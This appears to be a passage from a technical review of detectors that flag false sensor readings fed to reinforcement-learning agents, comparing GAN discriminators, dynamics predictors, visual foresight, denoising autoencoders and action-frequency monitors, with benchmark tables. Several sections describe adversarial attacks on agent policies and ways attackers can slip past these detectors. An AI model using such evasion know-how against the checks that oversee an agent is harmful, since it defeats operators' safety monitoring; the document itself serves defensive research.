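Common and rare transitions now get the same score, so no threshold can separate them. *The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection* (2025) states that when the real and generated distributions are equal, no discriminator can be more accurate than one that always names the more common class. With equal numbers of real and generated tuples, that accuracy is 50%.

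D* is undefined for a tuple that neither the environment nor the generator produces, and training does not determine the network's score for it. The same was true of "leaking" when every negative was "closed". Many false readings are tuples of this kind, including the cart's impossible jump from 0.10 to 0.30.

The valve example shows how the scores change as the generator improves. The row for a perfect match contains the true probabilities.

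| Generator's probabilities for open, closed and leaking | D* for "open" | D* for "closed" | D* for "leaking" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training: 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0 |
| Partly trained: 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Perfect match: 0.9, 0.1, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | undefined |
| Collapsed: 1, 0, 0 | 0.47 | 1 | undefined |

The last row shows mode collapse, a common failure in which the generator produces only some of the possible results. The discriminator then gives its highest score to the rarer real reading, so an attacker who falsely reported "closed" would get a perfect score.

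The false readings can still be detected, since the early discriminator correctly gives "leaking" a score of zero. But improving the generator can make the detector worse. A better generator stops producing "leaking", and as the discriminator keeps adjusting to newer fakes, nothing in the training preserves the earlier score.

### Does training get that far?

In practice, generators rarely match the data. *Alleviation of Gradient Exploding in GANs* (2019) notes that discriminators can often separate real from generated samples easily, although the theory predicts a constant output of 1/2. One reason is that the training data are finite. Two sets of samples from continuous distributions share no points, even if the distributions are identical, so a flexible discriminator can memorise which points are real. Memorising these points doesn't help it detect adversarial observations, because new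 clean readings are not in the training set either.

*GAN Ensemble for Anomaly Detection* (2020) gives a reason to be more optimistic about using the discriminator as a detector. A generator that fits the data badly produces flawed samples, such as shirts with asymmetrical sleeves, and some of these resemble real anomalies. A discriminator that learns to give the flawed samples low scores will then give the anomalies low scores too. *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Leveraging an Entire GAN* (2018) also argues that a low discriminator score is a good sign of an adversarial image. This depends on the discriminator giving high scores to every kind of real data, which a collapsed GAN may not do.

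On either account, the detector depends on which mistakes the generator makes, and a developer has little control over them. The developer can try many settings and keep the best, but needs known anomalies to test them on. Škvára, Pevný and Šmídl (2018), in *Are generative deep models for novelty detection truly better?*, measured how much this matters on 35 non-image datasets. They compared a GAN score, which combined the discriminator's output with a reconstruction error, with a nearest-neighbour method, which measures how far a sample lies from the closest training examples.

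When the researchers chose the settings using the test anomalies themselves, the GAN and the nearest-neighbour method both had an average AUROC of 0.90. They then chose settings more realistically, by checking only the 5% or 1% of training samples that each model rated most anomalous. The GAN's average fell to between 0.76 and 0.80, while the nearest-neighbour method's stayed at 0.88 or above. The GAN also took about 14 minutes to train on average, compared with less than a second for the nearest-neighbour method.

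### Keeping earlier generators

One fix is to keep using the poor fakes from early in training. *Old is Gold* (2020) first trains a GAN whose generator reconstructs normal images, and saves an early copy of the generator. It then retrains the discriminator to treat the final generator's good reconstructions as normal and the early copy's poor ones as anomalous. The retraining also uses anomalous examples made by averaging two poor reconstructions, which the survey *One-Class Classification* (2021) calls pseudo-anomaly images.

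The method outperformed earlier detectors on Caltech-256, a collection of photographs, even though the final generator could reconstruct outliers reasonably well. This suggests that training the generator too long no longer ruins the detector.

The formula for D* explains why. Suppose half of the valve's negatives come from the perfect generator and half from the early one. D* is then 0.59 for "open", 0.32 for "closed" and 0 for "leaking", so it ranks the three states sensibly again. The averaging step may transfer less well to simple sensors, because the average of two cart positions is another cart position and may be correct, while the average of two images usually looks like a double exposure.

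### Generating samples at the edge of the data

Another fix is to stop the generator from matching the data at all. Lee and colleagues did this with an image classifier, which they trained to name the category of each normal image but to spread its probability evenly over all categories for generated images.

Their generator was trained with two loss terms. The usual GAN term trained it to fool the discriminator, which kept its samples close to the data. The added term, the KL divergence between the uniform distribution and the classifier's output, favored samples that the classifier assigned to no class with confidence. Together, the two terms should push the samples to the edge of the data, where real examples are rare.

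With the threshold set to pass 95% of normal images, training with GAN-generated negatives raised the share of LSUN pictures that the detector caught from 14.0% to 39.1% when CIFAR-10 was the normal data, and from 46.3% to 98.9% when photographs of house numbers were. Hand-picked negatives were less reliable. With the house numbers as negatives for CIFAR-10, the detector caught only 10.5% of the LSUN pictures, down from 14.0% with no negatives.

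These results don't show that a GAN's discriminator can serve as the detector, because the detection score was the classifier's highest category probability. A transition detector doesn't sort inputs into categories, so a developer would also have to replace the loss term that pushes the generator towards the edge of the training data.

The generated samples may also leave gaps along the edge of the data. *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2019) notes that Lee and colleagues' two-dimensional demonstration used a classifier that had already trained on outliers near the data. In its own two-dimensional test, the samples covered only part of the edge, even after much tuning. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation* (2019) reports better coverage from a method that shifts each training sample away from the region the data occupy. In an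 attack detector, each gap contains false readings that the discriminator was never trained to reject.

### Choosing the discriminator with known outliers

Some discriminators from the middle of training may be good detectors, so a developer can save many versions and look for the best one. Kong and Ramanan (2021), in *OpenGAN*, found that neither the last version nor the one with the lowest training error worked. They instead chose the version that best separated normal images from a validation set of real outliers. They also trained the GAN on the internal values (features) of an existing image classifier, which worked better than training on pixels.

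In their simplest test, Kong and Ramanan treated some categories of a dataset as normal and the rest as outliers. The AUROC ranged from 0.907 on TinyImageNet, which has 200 categories, to 0.999 on handwritten digits. These figures are probably optimistic, because they used validation data both to choose the discriminator and to report its performance.

A harder test used TinyImageNet as the normal data and four other datasets as outliers. The researchers used one outlier dataset to choose the discriminator, then tested it on each of the four. With features, the AUROC never fell below 0.934. With pixels, it fell to 0.550 when they used CIFAR-10 to choose the discriminator and tested it on handwritten digits. An ordinary classifier trained on the outliers, without a generator, did worse, with an AUROC as low as 0.699 with features and 0.100 with pixels.

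The method was less successful on street scenes, where the task was to find pixels of unfamiliar objects such as strollers. The chosen discriminator had an AUROC of 0.709, while the existing image classifier's confidence reached 0.721. Adding real outlier pixels to the training data raised the GAN's AUROC to 0.885, but a classifier trained with those pixels and no generator reached 0.861, so most of the improvement came from the real outliers.

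To apply this repair to transitions, a developer would need examples of attacks, but only to choose the discriminator, not to train it. The TinyImageNet results suggest that a discriminator chosen using one kind of outlier can also detect other kinds if the features are good. Real attackers may be harder to anticipate than a new set of images, because they can also use a discriminator to make their perturbations look real, as *SEBA* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) does.

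### Scoring by reconstruction or energy

A developer can also replace the discriminator's probability with another score, such as reconstruction error, which measures how badly the GAN reproduces a sample. Kong and Ramanan compared the two scores using a type of GAN that can reconstruct its inputs. The discriminator's output had the higher AUROC in all six comparisons, though sometimes by only 0.001. They had used known outliers to select every model, so the result is weak evidence about a discriminator selected without them.

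Energy-based GANs use a different loss. The discriminator outputs an energy, which should be low for real samples and high for generated ones, up to a margin m:

loss = D(real sample) + max(0, m − D(generated sample))

This loss doesn't avoid the equilibrium problem. If real and generated samples are equally likely at a given point, and the energy D there is between 0 and m, the two terms sum to D + (m − D) = m. Every energy in that range gives the same loss, so training no longer determines which one the discriminator outputs.

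However, if the discriminator's energy is the squared distance between a sample and a prediction, it grows as the sample moves away from the prediction. Even a sample unlike anything in training then gets a meaningful score, provided the prediction is accurate.

### A vehicle that checks its commands and its images

The closest system on a real robot uses an energy of this kind. In *Adversarial Learning-Based On-Line Anomaly Monitoring for Assured Autonomy*, Patel, Saridena and colleagues (2018) built two monitors for a ground vehicle that steers using a camera.

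The controller monitor checks whether a steering command suits the current image. Its discriminator predicts a command from the image, and the energy is the squared difference between this prediction and the command under test. The generator is used only during training, to produce commands for the discriminator to reject. In operation, the monitor calculates the energy of many evenly spaced commands and finds the command with the lowest energy. It raises an alarm if the actual command is too far from that one.

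The system monitor checks whether the next image is consistent with the controller's steering command. It uses the last four images to predict the next one under each of 15 steering commands, then finds the prediction most similar to the actual image. It raises an alarm if the command for that prediction is very different from the one the controller sent.

The GAN discriminator therefore scores pairs of observation and action, (o, a), and does not take the next observation as input. The video predictor is used to check the transition. The predictor was also trained against another discriminator to make its images less blurry, but that discriminator doesn't contribute to the alarm.

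To test the monitors, a human driver overrode the controller and steered the vehicle into a wall by turning right too late or left too early. The controller monitor received the driver's bad commands as if the controller had sent them. The system monitor received the controller's correct commands with images from the overridden drive. Patel and colleagues present example plots in which the monitors respond to these errors, but report no detection or false-positive rates.

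The researchers list attacks on sensors among the problems the controller monitor should detect, but their tests did not alter any images. An altered image would reach both the controller and its monitor. The monitor could detect the attack only if the image affected the two differently, because the command would look normal if both were misled in the same way.

Baydoun, Rayanbakhsh and colleagues (2018), in *A Multi-Perspective Approach to Anomaly Detection for Self-Aware Embodied Agents*, came closer to judging transitions with a GAN. Their discriminators received a camera frame and its optical flow, a map of how each part of the picture moves between that frame and the next. This input covers two consecutive observations but not the action. The anomaly score was the difference between the discriminators' outputs for the observed data and for the generators' version of it, so the outputs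 didn't need a fixed meaning.

The vehicle normally patrolled a rectangular route. When it had to steer around a pedestrian, the score rose above the threshold. The camera images were accurate, so the test shows that the discriminators responded to an unusual event, but not whether they could recognise a false reading. The paper gives no error rates.

### Flagging unreliable transitions in offline learning

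In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns only from recorded data. It can practise in a learned model of the environment, but the model may be wrong where the recordings are sparse. MOAN, a method by Yang and colleagues, uses a GAN to find these places. The learned model serves as the generator, and the discriminator's output helps set a penalty on the agent's reward.

This is close to what an alarm would need, because the discriminator evaluates the whole transition, including the action. MOAN came first or within 5% of first on 7 of 12 standard datasets. In a simulation of a hopping robot, its penalties also tracked the model's true errors more closely than did the penalties from MOPO, an earlier method. But the comparison doesn't isolate the discriminator's effect, because MOAN's penalty also includes the model's uncertainty.

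The published formula has a problem too. It subtracts this amount from the reward:

η × (model uncertainty + √(2D))

Here η sets the size of the penalty. Yang and colleagues write that unlikely transitions should lose reward, but D is higher for transitions that look real, so the formula penalises realistic transitions more, perhaps because of a misprint.

The equilibrium objection also applies. Yang and colleagues want a generator whose output the discriminator can't distinguish from the recordings. If training achieved this, D would be 1/2 for every realistic transition and √(2D) would always be 1, so the discriminator would no longer show where the model is unreliable. MOAN may avoid this because its generator is also trained to predict the recorded data, with an adjustable weight on fooling the discriminator. If this weight is small, the generator may keep making errors that the discriminator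 can detect.

Yang and colleagues did not test the discriminator on altered observations. Its negative examples were the model's ordinary prediction errors, which may look nothing like the readings an attacker would choose.

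## How does a discriminator differ from a model that predicts the next observation?

Most published transition detectors use no negative examples, so the developer doesn't have to guess what an attack will look like. They learn from clean recordings to predict the next observation o' from o and a, and they raise an alarm when the actual o' is far from the prediction or improbable under it. However, a poor prediction makes a normal transition look false.

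### Error and likelihood

The simplest score is the squared prediction error. A network f takes o and a and returns one predicted observation, and the score is its squared distance from the actual one:

error = ‖o' − f(o, a)‖²

Training minimises the average of this quantity over clean transitions, so the best possible f returns the mean of the observations that can follow o and a.

The likelihood score also considers how much the results normally vary. The network predicts a probability distribution, usually a Gaussian (a bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The score is the negative logarithm of the density at the actual reading. For a single sensor:

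−log p(o' | o, a) = (o' − μ)² / (2σ²) + log σ + a constant

Squared error and negative log-likelihood rank transitions in the same order only if σ is constant. Suppose a cart's position sensor has a σ of 0.01 near the centre of the track and 0.10 near the ends. A gap of 0.05 between the reading and the prediction gives a squared error of 0.0025 in both places, but it is five standard deviations near the centre and half of one near the ends. Without the constant term, the negative log-likelihood is 7.9 near the centre and −2.2 near the ends, so only the reading near the centre looks suspicious.

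The log σ term causes a different problem. A perfectly predicted reading near the end of the track scores −2.3, while a reading near the centre that is two standard deviations off scores −2.6. The perfectly predicted reading has the higher score, and so looks more anomalous, because every reading has a low density where the sensor is noisy.

A discriminator estimates a density ratio instead. If its negatives keep the clean o and a and replace only o', the logarithm of the ratio is

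log p(o' | o, a) − log q(o' | o, a)

The likelihood score is the first term with its sign reversed. When o' in the negatives is drawn uniformly at random, the second term is constant, so an ideal discriminator ranks transitions exactly as an ideal likelihood model does. Squared error gives the same ranking if the noise is also Gaussian with the same spread everywhere and in every sensor.

With other negatives, the discriminator and the likelihood model can disagree. Suppose the valve can also report "half open", and after the action "open valve" the next reading is "open" with probability 0.8, "closed" with probability 0.1 and "half open" with probability 0.1. A likelihood model gives "closed" and "half open" the same score. If "closed" makes up 50% of all recorded readings and "half open" only 5%, a discriminator trained with shuffled next observations as negatives has a D* of 0.1 / (0.1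 + 0.5) = 0.17 for "closed" and 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.05) = 0.67 for "half open", so it treats "closed" as more suspicious. This ranking is better than the likelihood model's if the attacker replays old readings at random, because "closed" would then appear ten times as often as "half open", but worse if the attacker prefers "half open".

### A transition with two equally likely outcomes

A ball falls onto the tip of a wedge and rolls to position −1 or +1 with equal probability, never stopping at 0. The position sensor's error has a standard deviation of 0.01. An attacker might report −1, 0 or +1, and a good detector should reject only 0.

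The table gives the scores of several detectors, where a higher score means a more anomalous reading. The discriminator's negative examples were drawn uniformly between −2 and 2.

| Score | At −1 or +1 (real) | At 0 (impossible) |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error of the best single prediction | 1 | 0 |
| Negative log-likelihood under one Gaussian | 1.42 | 0.92 |
| Smallest squared error among 1,000 samples from that Gaussian | about 0 | about 0 |
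| Average distance to samples from the true distribution | 1 | 1 |
| Smallest squared error among 1,000 samples from the true distribution | about 0 | about 0.9 |
| 1 − D* of an ideal discriminator | 0.01 | 1 |

The best single prediction is the mean, 0, so the first detector classifies both real outcomes as anomalous and the impossible one as normal. Predicting a Gaussian doesn't help, because it has only one peak. A Gaussian fitted to these outcomes has a mean of 0 and a σ of 1, so its density is highest at 0, the impossible outcome.

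The discriminator gets the order right because many negative examples are near 0, where real readings don't occur. Using shuffled next observations as negatives would not work here, because none of them would be near 0.

A predictor can also get the order right, but only if it has both a distribution with two peaks and a suitable score. The predictor in the fourth row has two peaks, but its score is the average distance to its samples. A reading of +1 is at distance 0 from half of the samples and 2 from the other half, which averages to 1. The midpoint is at distance 1 from all of them, so both get the same score.

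Prashant and colleagues want random transitions to count as anomalous, so they define an anomaly by how far the next state is from its expected value, or from the most frequent next state when states are discrete. A valve that sticks one time in ten would therefore look anomalous each time it sticks. They chose this definition because an agent can't be confident about its actions where the results are very random. An attack detector that used this definition would raise false alarms in those same situations.

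Mittag and colleagues point out that a large prediction error is ambiguous even without two distinct outcomes, since the network may be too small or the effects of an action may be hard to learn. They added ACTI's backward model to cancel out this difficulty, because a transition that is hard to predict forwards may also be hard to predict backwards. But a version with only the forward model had a similar AUROC and raised alarms sooner, and they recommend it.

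### Sampling the possible next observations

Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, built a predictor that can represent several possible outcomes. It uses a separate network for each sensor, and each network learns quantiles. Given the level 10%, for example, a network returns the value that the next reading should fall below one time in ten. Giving it random levels produces random samples of the next reading, and the distribution of these samples can have more than one peak. The networks are recurrent, so they carry a memory of earlier readings from step to step, but they don't receive the agent's actions.

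The anomaly score is the average distance between the actual observation and 40 samples, eight from each of five separately trained sets of networks. This is the score in the fourth row of the table, so it wouldn't flag the impossible midpoint even if the samples were perfect.

Danesh and Fern tested the detector in seven simulated environments with four kinds of sensor fault and four kinds of changed dynamics. In CartPole, its quantile networks reached an AUROC of 0.98 for sensor faults and 0.84 for changed dynamics. A similar recurrent network that predicted a single value reached 0.94 and 0.77. The quantile networks were also better on average across all environments, which suggests that modelling the randomness is useful. The one large exception was sensor faults in Walker2D, a simulated walking robot, where the quantile networks reached only 0.74 and the single-value network reached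 1.00.

When Danesh and Fern replaced the memory with a short window of recent readings, the AUROC on Acrobot fell from 0.89 to 0.78.

The alarms were less useful than the AUROCs suggest. For sensor faults in CartPole, the average detection delay was about five steps, but 17% of clean steps also set off an alarm. Random alarms that went off independently on 17% of steps would have about the same average delay.

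Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, introduced the probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM), which does use the action. It consists of five networks, each of which predicts a Gaussian for every sensor. The networks start from different random weights and train on different random selections of the data, so they tend to differ where the data are sparse. The detector scores a transition in three steps:

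1. Each network draws 200 samples of the next observation from its Gaussian, which gives 1,000 samples in total.
2. The detector calculates the mean squared difference between each sample and the actual observation.
3. The smallest of these differences is the anomaly score.

Because PEDM takes the minimum, one sample close to the observation is enough for a transition to pass. Haider and colleagues also tried the mean, the median and the maximum, and the minimum worked best in all their tests. They acknowledge that, in theory, with enough samples, one will land close to any observation, including a false one. In the ball example, each network would learn the broad Gaussian centred on 0, and 1,000 samples would cover the whole range between the two outcomes. PEDM would accept both real outcomes, which is an improvement on the single prediction, but it would also accept the midpoint. In the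 experiments, which had at least five sensor values, 1,000 samples were too few to cause this problem.

Haider and colleagues compared four ways of scoring the same networks' predictions. The disturbances they tested included heavier robot parts, altered actions and an outside force on the robot. The table gives the AUROC, with the number of sensor values in brackets.

| Score | CartPole (5) | HalfCheetah (23) | Pusher (20) | Reacher (17) |
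|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest sampled error | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Likelihood | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Probability of a reading at least as extreme | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Spread of the samples | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

The likelihood does almost as well as the sampled error with five sensor values, but clearly worse with 23. Haider and colleagues explain that in many dimensions, tiny prediction errors can make a normal observation look extremely unlikely. Suppose a network predicts a σ of 0.001 for one sensor, and its prediction of the sensor's value is off by 0.01. That error adds 50 to the negative log-likelihood, but the squared error is only 0.0001.

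The spread of the samples performs poorly because the networks often make the same mistake with the same confidence. It also has a more basic weakness for detecting attacks: it doesn't depend on the actual next observation. A false o' after a familiar o and a leaves the spread unchanged. The spread can rise only at the following step, when the false o' becomes part of the networks' input.

These tests changed the physics or the actions, not the sensors. Haider and colleagues also ran PEDM on Danesh and Fern's sensor faults, where its average AUROC ranged from 0.85 to 1.00 across environments. That was higher than the quantile networks' published result in three environments and lower in four. The comparison is uncertain because Haider and colleagues could not reproduce the published results.

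Including the action seems to help only a little on average. When Mittag and colleagues removed it from ACTI, the average AUROC fell by 0.01. One likely reason is that a trained agent usually takes the same action after the same observation, so a model can often infer the action.

### Comparing actions instead of observations

A false observation matters only if it changes what the agent does. *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2017) describes a detector based on this idea. A network predicts the current video frame from the previous frames and actions. The agent's policy then computes action probabilities for the predicted frame and for the received frame, and the anomaly score is the distance between the two sets of probabilities.

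Suppose the policy assigns left, stay and right probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 on the predicted frame, but 0.10, 0.10 and 0.80 on the received one. The absolute differences add up to 0.80 + 0.05 + 0.75 = 1.6, out of a possible 2. The two frames may look the same to a person, because an attacker can mislead the policy with only tiny changes to the pixels. An ordinary prediction-error score could easily miss such changes among the frame predictor's own errors.

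After an alarm, the agent chooses its action from the predicted frame, so it can continue its task. A plain discriminator produces only a score, so it gives the agent no frame to act on.

Lin and colleagues tested the method on five Atari games. They trained each frame predictor on a million frames, then attacked the agent at half of the steps, chosen at random. The detector compared favourably with three detectors designed for single images. They counted only attacks that changed the agent's action, which are the ones the detector's score is designed to find. The attacker also didn't know about the detector.

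The method depends heavily on the frame predictor. In Pong, detection improved as the predictor became more accurate. Lin and colleagues consider the method suitable for games and controlled settings such as indoor robotics, but not yet for the open world, where the next frame is much less certain. As in the ball example, randomness is also a problem. If an opponent may move up or down, a predictor that averages the two produces a frame that never occurs, and the policy may act differently on that frame than on either real one.

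The previous frames may also be false. Lin and colleagues argue that this does little harm because the attacker designs the changes to mislead the policy, not the frame predictor. Their detector kept responding during attacks on 200 consecutive frames.

Later results limit this argument. Tekgul and Marchal (2021), in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, attacked a Pong agent that used visual foresight. Pong scores run from −21 to 21. The agent scored 21 both without an attack and against an attack that calculates a new alteration for every state. Against four attacks that reuse a fixed alteration, it averaged 0.7, 0.4, −19.7 and −21. All the attacks had the same limit on the size of the change, so size does not explain the difference. The predictor may copy a pattern that appears in every past frame into the frame it predicts, so that the predicted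 and actual frames mislead the policy in the same way.

The defence worked better in the game Freeway, where the agent scored 32 when it was not attacked. Under the same four attacks, it scored between 21 and 26 with visual foresight and between 0.5 and 4 without it.

### Detecting and repairing false observations

Xiong et al. also replace suspicious observations, but they use two networks that reconstruct observations instead of predicting them. Both are recurrent autoencoders, which compress a sequence of observations into a few numbers and rebuild it. The first network, the detector, trains only on clean sequences and raises an alarm if any reading in the latest observation differs from its reconstruction by more than a threshold. The second, the denoiser, trains to turn altered observations back into the originals, and the agent uses its output only after an alarm.

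The detector's input includes the observation it classifies. A model that predicts the next observation can't copy a false reading into its output, because it makes its prediction before the reading arrives. An autoencoder does receive the reading and can copy it, which Mittag and colleagues list as the main limitation of reconstruction scores. The detector also doesn't receive the action, so it can only learn which sequences of observations are normal for this particular agent.

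Xiong et al. tested the defence on five simulated robots, each with two kinds of policy, against four attacks:

- the opposite attack looks for readings that change the agent's action as much as possible;
- the Q-function attack looks for readings that lead to an action with a low estimated future reward;
- the optimal attack uses a second agent, trained to choose harmful alterations;
- the enchanting attack plans a harmful series of actions, then alters the readings so that the agent takes them.

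They measured detection with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of attacked steps that set off an alarm). A perfect detector scores 1. The lowest scores were 0.82 under the opposite attack and 0.88 under the optimal attack, both for one policy on Hopper, a one-legged robot. All the others were above 0.94. The detector missed almost no attacked steps in the two Hopper cases, so false alarms caused the low scores. An F1 of 0.82 with nothing missed means about 30% of the alarms were false.

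The F1 scores may be optimistic. Xiong et al. tuned each threshold to bring the share of missed attacks close to zero and then to maximize F1. This requires examples of attacks, so an operator with only clean data could not do it.

The denoiser trained on altered observations from the opposite and Q-function attacks only, but it also helped against the other two. How much of the reward the agents recovered varied widely:

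| Robot and policy type | Attack | Reward under attack | With the defence | With the defence, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, TD3 | Opposite | 1,770 | 8,946 | 8,935 |
| Hopper, PPO | Opposite | 271 | 2,615 | 3,201 |
| Walker2D, PPO | Optimal | −38 | 1,393 | 3,980 |
| Ant, PPO | Q-function | −157 | 1,042 | 5,538 |

HalfCheetah recovered all of its normal reward, while Ant regained only about a fifth. The denoiser's average error doesn't explain this difference, at least under the opposite attack, where the error was smallest for Ant, at about 0.02 per reading, compared with about 0.05 for HalfCheetah. Xiong et al. prove that for some kinds of policy, the possible loss of reward is at most a constant times the denoiser's largest error. The largest error can be high even when the average is low, and the constant can differ between robots.

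The agents kept at least 91% of their original reward when nobody attacked, because the detector was correct on at least 95% of clean steps.

Xiong et al. then gave the attacker access to both networks. The reward fell by up to 28% compared with the same defence against an unaware attacker, but in other cases it rose, once by 63%. An attacker who knows about the defence can always use the original attack, so a rise means that the new attack was poorly optimised and that stronger attacks on this defence probably exist.

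### Watching only the agent's actions

A detector can also use the agent's actions instead of its observations. Tekgul and Marchal's Action Distribution Divergence Detector (AD3) records how often each action follows another. An attack tends to change these frequencies because it pushes the agent into choices it wouldn't normally make.

AD3 first learns the normal frequencies from clean episodes (12 in the Pong tests). During operation, it keeps a running count for the current episode and calculates the KL divergence between the current and normal frequencies. If an agent normally follows "up" with another "up" 80% of the time and now does so only 50% of the time, the divergence for that action is about 0.2. AD3 raises an alarm if the divergence stays above a threshold for long enough. It sets this threshold using another 24 clean episodes.

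In Pong, AD3 detected all five tested attacks against three differently trained agents, with no false alarms. In Freeway, it was perfect in 12 of 15 combinations of attack and agent, and some attacks were harder to detect because they changed only 20% to 30% of the agent's actions. It was also weaker in Breakout, where an attacked agent often loses before AD3 has recorded enough actions.

The counts are unreliable at first, so AD3 ignored the first 400 steps of each episode in Pong and Freeway. This makes AD3 of little use when an early mistake is dangerous. Tekgul and Marchal also note that an attacker could stay hidden by targeting only a few important moments, or by altering observations less often, though altering them less often would do less damage. A transition detector could in principle respond to a single false observation.

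### What each detector needs

| Detector | What the developer must supply | When it is likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminator | Clean tuples and negative examples | The negatives don't resemble the false readings |
| Predictor of the next observation, such as PEDM | Clean tuples and an accurate model of the dynamics | Normal results are very random or hard to predict |
| Visual foresight | An accurate frame predictor and the policy itself | The predicted frame also misleads the policy |
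| Detect-and-denoise | Clean sequences, and altered copies to train the denoiser | The autoencoder reproduces the false reading |
| AD3 | The actions from clean episodes | The attack is brief, or the policy changes |

These designs need different kinds of access to the policy. Visual foresight runs the policy a second time at every step. Xiong et al. need the policy and an estimate of future reward only to create altered observations for training. AD3 needs only a record of the actions, so an operator could use it with an agent whose network is secret.

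A predictor is the easier choice for a robot with a few accurate sensors and nearly deterministic motion, because a single prediction is adequate and the developer doesn't need negative examples. A discriminator is more useful where an action can have several distinct results, provided that the developer can generate negatives that fall between those results.

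## How well do transition detectors work in tests?

In simulation, the best detectors recognise noisy or failing sensors almost perfectly. They do much worse when every reading still looks plausible, and their alarms often come too late to prevent an accident. Most of this evidence is about methods that predict the next observation or detect unusual readings, because the main comparisons include no discriminator trained on negative examples.

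### Nine faults on a moon lander

In *OOD-RL-Bench* (July 2026), Mittag and colleagues tested eight detectors on LunarLander, a Gymnasium environment in which the agent lands a small craft by firing one of three engines or none. Eight readings give the craft's position, velocity, tilt and spin, and whether each leg touches the ground. The researchers trained one agent, fitted the detectors to 30 of its clean episodes, and ran 20 episodes with each of nine faults. Episodes lasted up to 500 steps, and the fault always began a third of the way through.

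Three detectors came first on at least one fault:

- window statistics, which summarises recent readings by their averages, spread and similar measures;
- density, which measures how common the current readings are in the clean data;
- PEDM, which compares the next observation with samples from learned models of the dynamics.

The last column of the table gives the share of clean steps that set off an alarm when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of faulty steps.

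| Fault | Best detector | AUROC | Clean steps that set off an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise on every sensor | Window statistics | 0.999 | 0% |
| Readings that randomly drop to zero | Window statistics | 0.998 | 0% |
| Values shuffled across time | Window statistics | 0.999 | 0% |
| Sudden shift in all readings | Density | 0.997 | 1% |
| Every movement enlarged | PEDM | 0.927 | 17% |
| Stuck engine | Density | 0.919 | 51% |
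| Movements that gradually become larger | PEDM | 0.869 | 49% |
| Delayed readings | PEDM | 0.697 | 85% |
| Movement enlarged only when the main engine fires | PEDM | 0.636 | 88% |

Noise, dropouts, shuffled values and sudden shifts all leave traces in the readings, so a detector can find them without knowing how the craft moves. Delayed readings leave almost no trace of this kind. The window statistics detector was nearly perfect on noise but had an AUROC of only 0.533 on delays. PEDM did better, but a threshold that caught most delayed readings would be useless in practice.

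PEDM had the best average over the nine faults, 0.874, followed by window statistics with 0.839 and density with 0.730. The weakest detector, which adds up small deviations over time, averaged 0.495.

The low score for the main-engine fault may be partly due to the benchmark's labels, which count every step after the fault begins as faulty, even though the craft moves normally whenever the main engine is off. If the engine fires on 30% of steps, a perfect one-step detector would detect the fault on those steps and do no better than chance on the other 70%, so its AUROC would be about 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. Mittag and colleagues excluded this fault on LunarLander in their later study of the ACTI detector. At least one of the agents they checked took the chosen action on fewer than 20% or more than 80% of clean steps.

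Each AUROC also depends on the size of the fault. PEDM's AUROC was 0.608 when the researchers enlarged the craft's movements by 15% and 0.826 when they enlarged them by 60%. It reached the 0.927 in the table only when the movements were more than twice their normal size.

PEDM's strict threshold also delayed its alarms. When every movement was enlarged, PEDM took 297 steps on average to raise its first alarm, compared with 27 for window statistics. The AUROC of window statistics was only slightly lower, at 0.899. On the main-engine fault, PEDM raised no alarm before the episodes ended.

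### Why late steps must be compared with late steps

Many tests compare late, faulty steps with early, clean ones, but scores can drift even in clean episodes. For example, a prediction model may make larger errors when the craft touches the ground, which happens late in the episode whether or not a sensor is broken.

The distortion can be so large that a "detector" that ignores the readings and returns only the current step number gets a perfect AUROC of 1 on any fault that begins partway through an episode. This happens because every late step scores higher than every early step.

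Mittag and colleagues avoid this problem with matched-time evaluation. They pair each faulty episode with a clean one that has the same random seed, and compare faulty scores only with clean scores from the same time steps. The step counter gives both episodes identical scores, so its AUROC is 0.5.

The change most affected a detector that measures how quickly similar trajectories move apart. Its average AUROC fell almost to the level of guessing. PEDM's average AUROC fell only from 0.935 to 0.874, so most of its apparent performance was real.

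The researchers confirmed the cause by labelling the late steps of clean episodes as faulty. A sound detector should score about 0.5 on these false labels. The detector that had lost the most scored 0.812, and five others, including PEDM, scored between 0.64 and 0.68. Density scored 0.376 because its scores fell during clean episodes, so the usual comparison would underrate it. In the ACTI study, eight of fifteen detectors failed a similar check.

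Matched-time evaluation doesn't separate a fault from its consequences. A stuck engine pushes the craft into places it would not normally visit, while the craft in the matched clean run stays on its usual path. The density method ranked first on this fault because it detected those unusual places. It had no information about the engine, and the log recorded only the action the agent had requested.

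An operator has no matching clean episode to compare with, but can still correct for drift by comparing each score with the normal range for that time step. ACTI does this with ranges that Mittag and colleagues estimate from clean episodes. Using a range for each time step instead of one for the whole episode raised the AUROC by 0.009 and triggered the first alarm about 16 steps earlier.

### A larger comparison

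The ACTI study, the broader of the two tests, covers LunarLander, the two-link pendulum Acrobot, three simulated walking or running robots and a simplified version of the video game Breakout. Mittag and colleagues trained ten agents in each environment and fitted fifteen detectors separately for each agent. Using several agents matters because a result from a single agent may depend on how that agent behaves.

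The table shows six of the fifteen detectors. DEXTER computes 794 statistics for each sensor over a short window. The "single forward model" predicts one next state from the current state and action. The delays are for thresholds that let about 95% of clean steps pass.

| Detector | AUROC | Clean steps that set off an alarm at 95% detection | Average delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACTI | 0.958 | 12.8% | 11.1 |
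| PEDM | 0.917 | 22.0% | 12.5 |
| Single forward model | 0.911 | 24.0% | 11.8 |
| DEXTER | 0.905 | 20.6% | 46.4 |
| Window statistics | 0.898 | 22.1% | 38.9 |
| Density | 0.715 | 60.8% | 47.2 |

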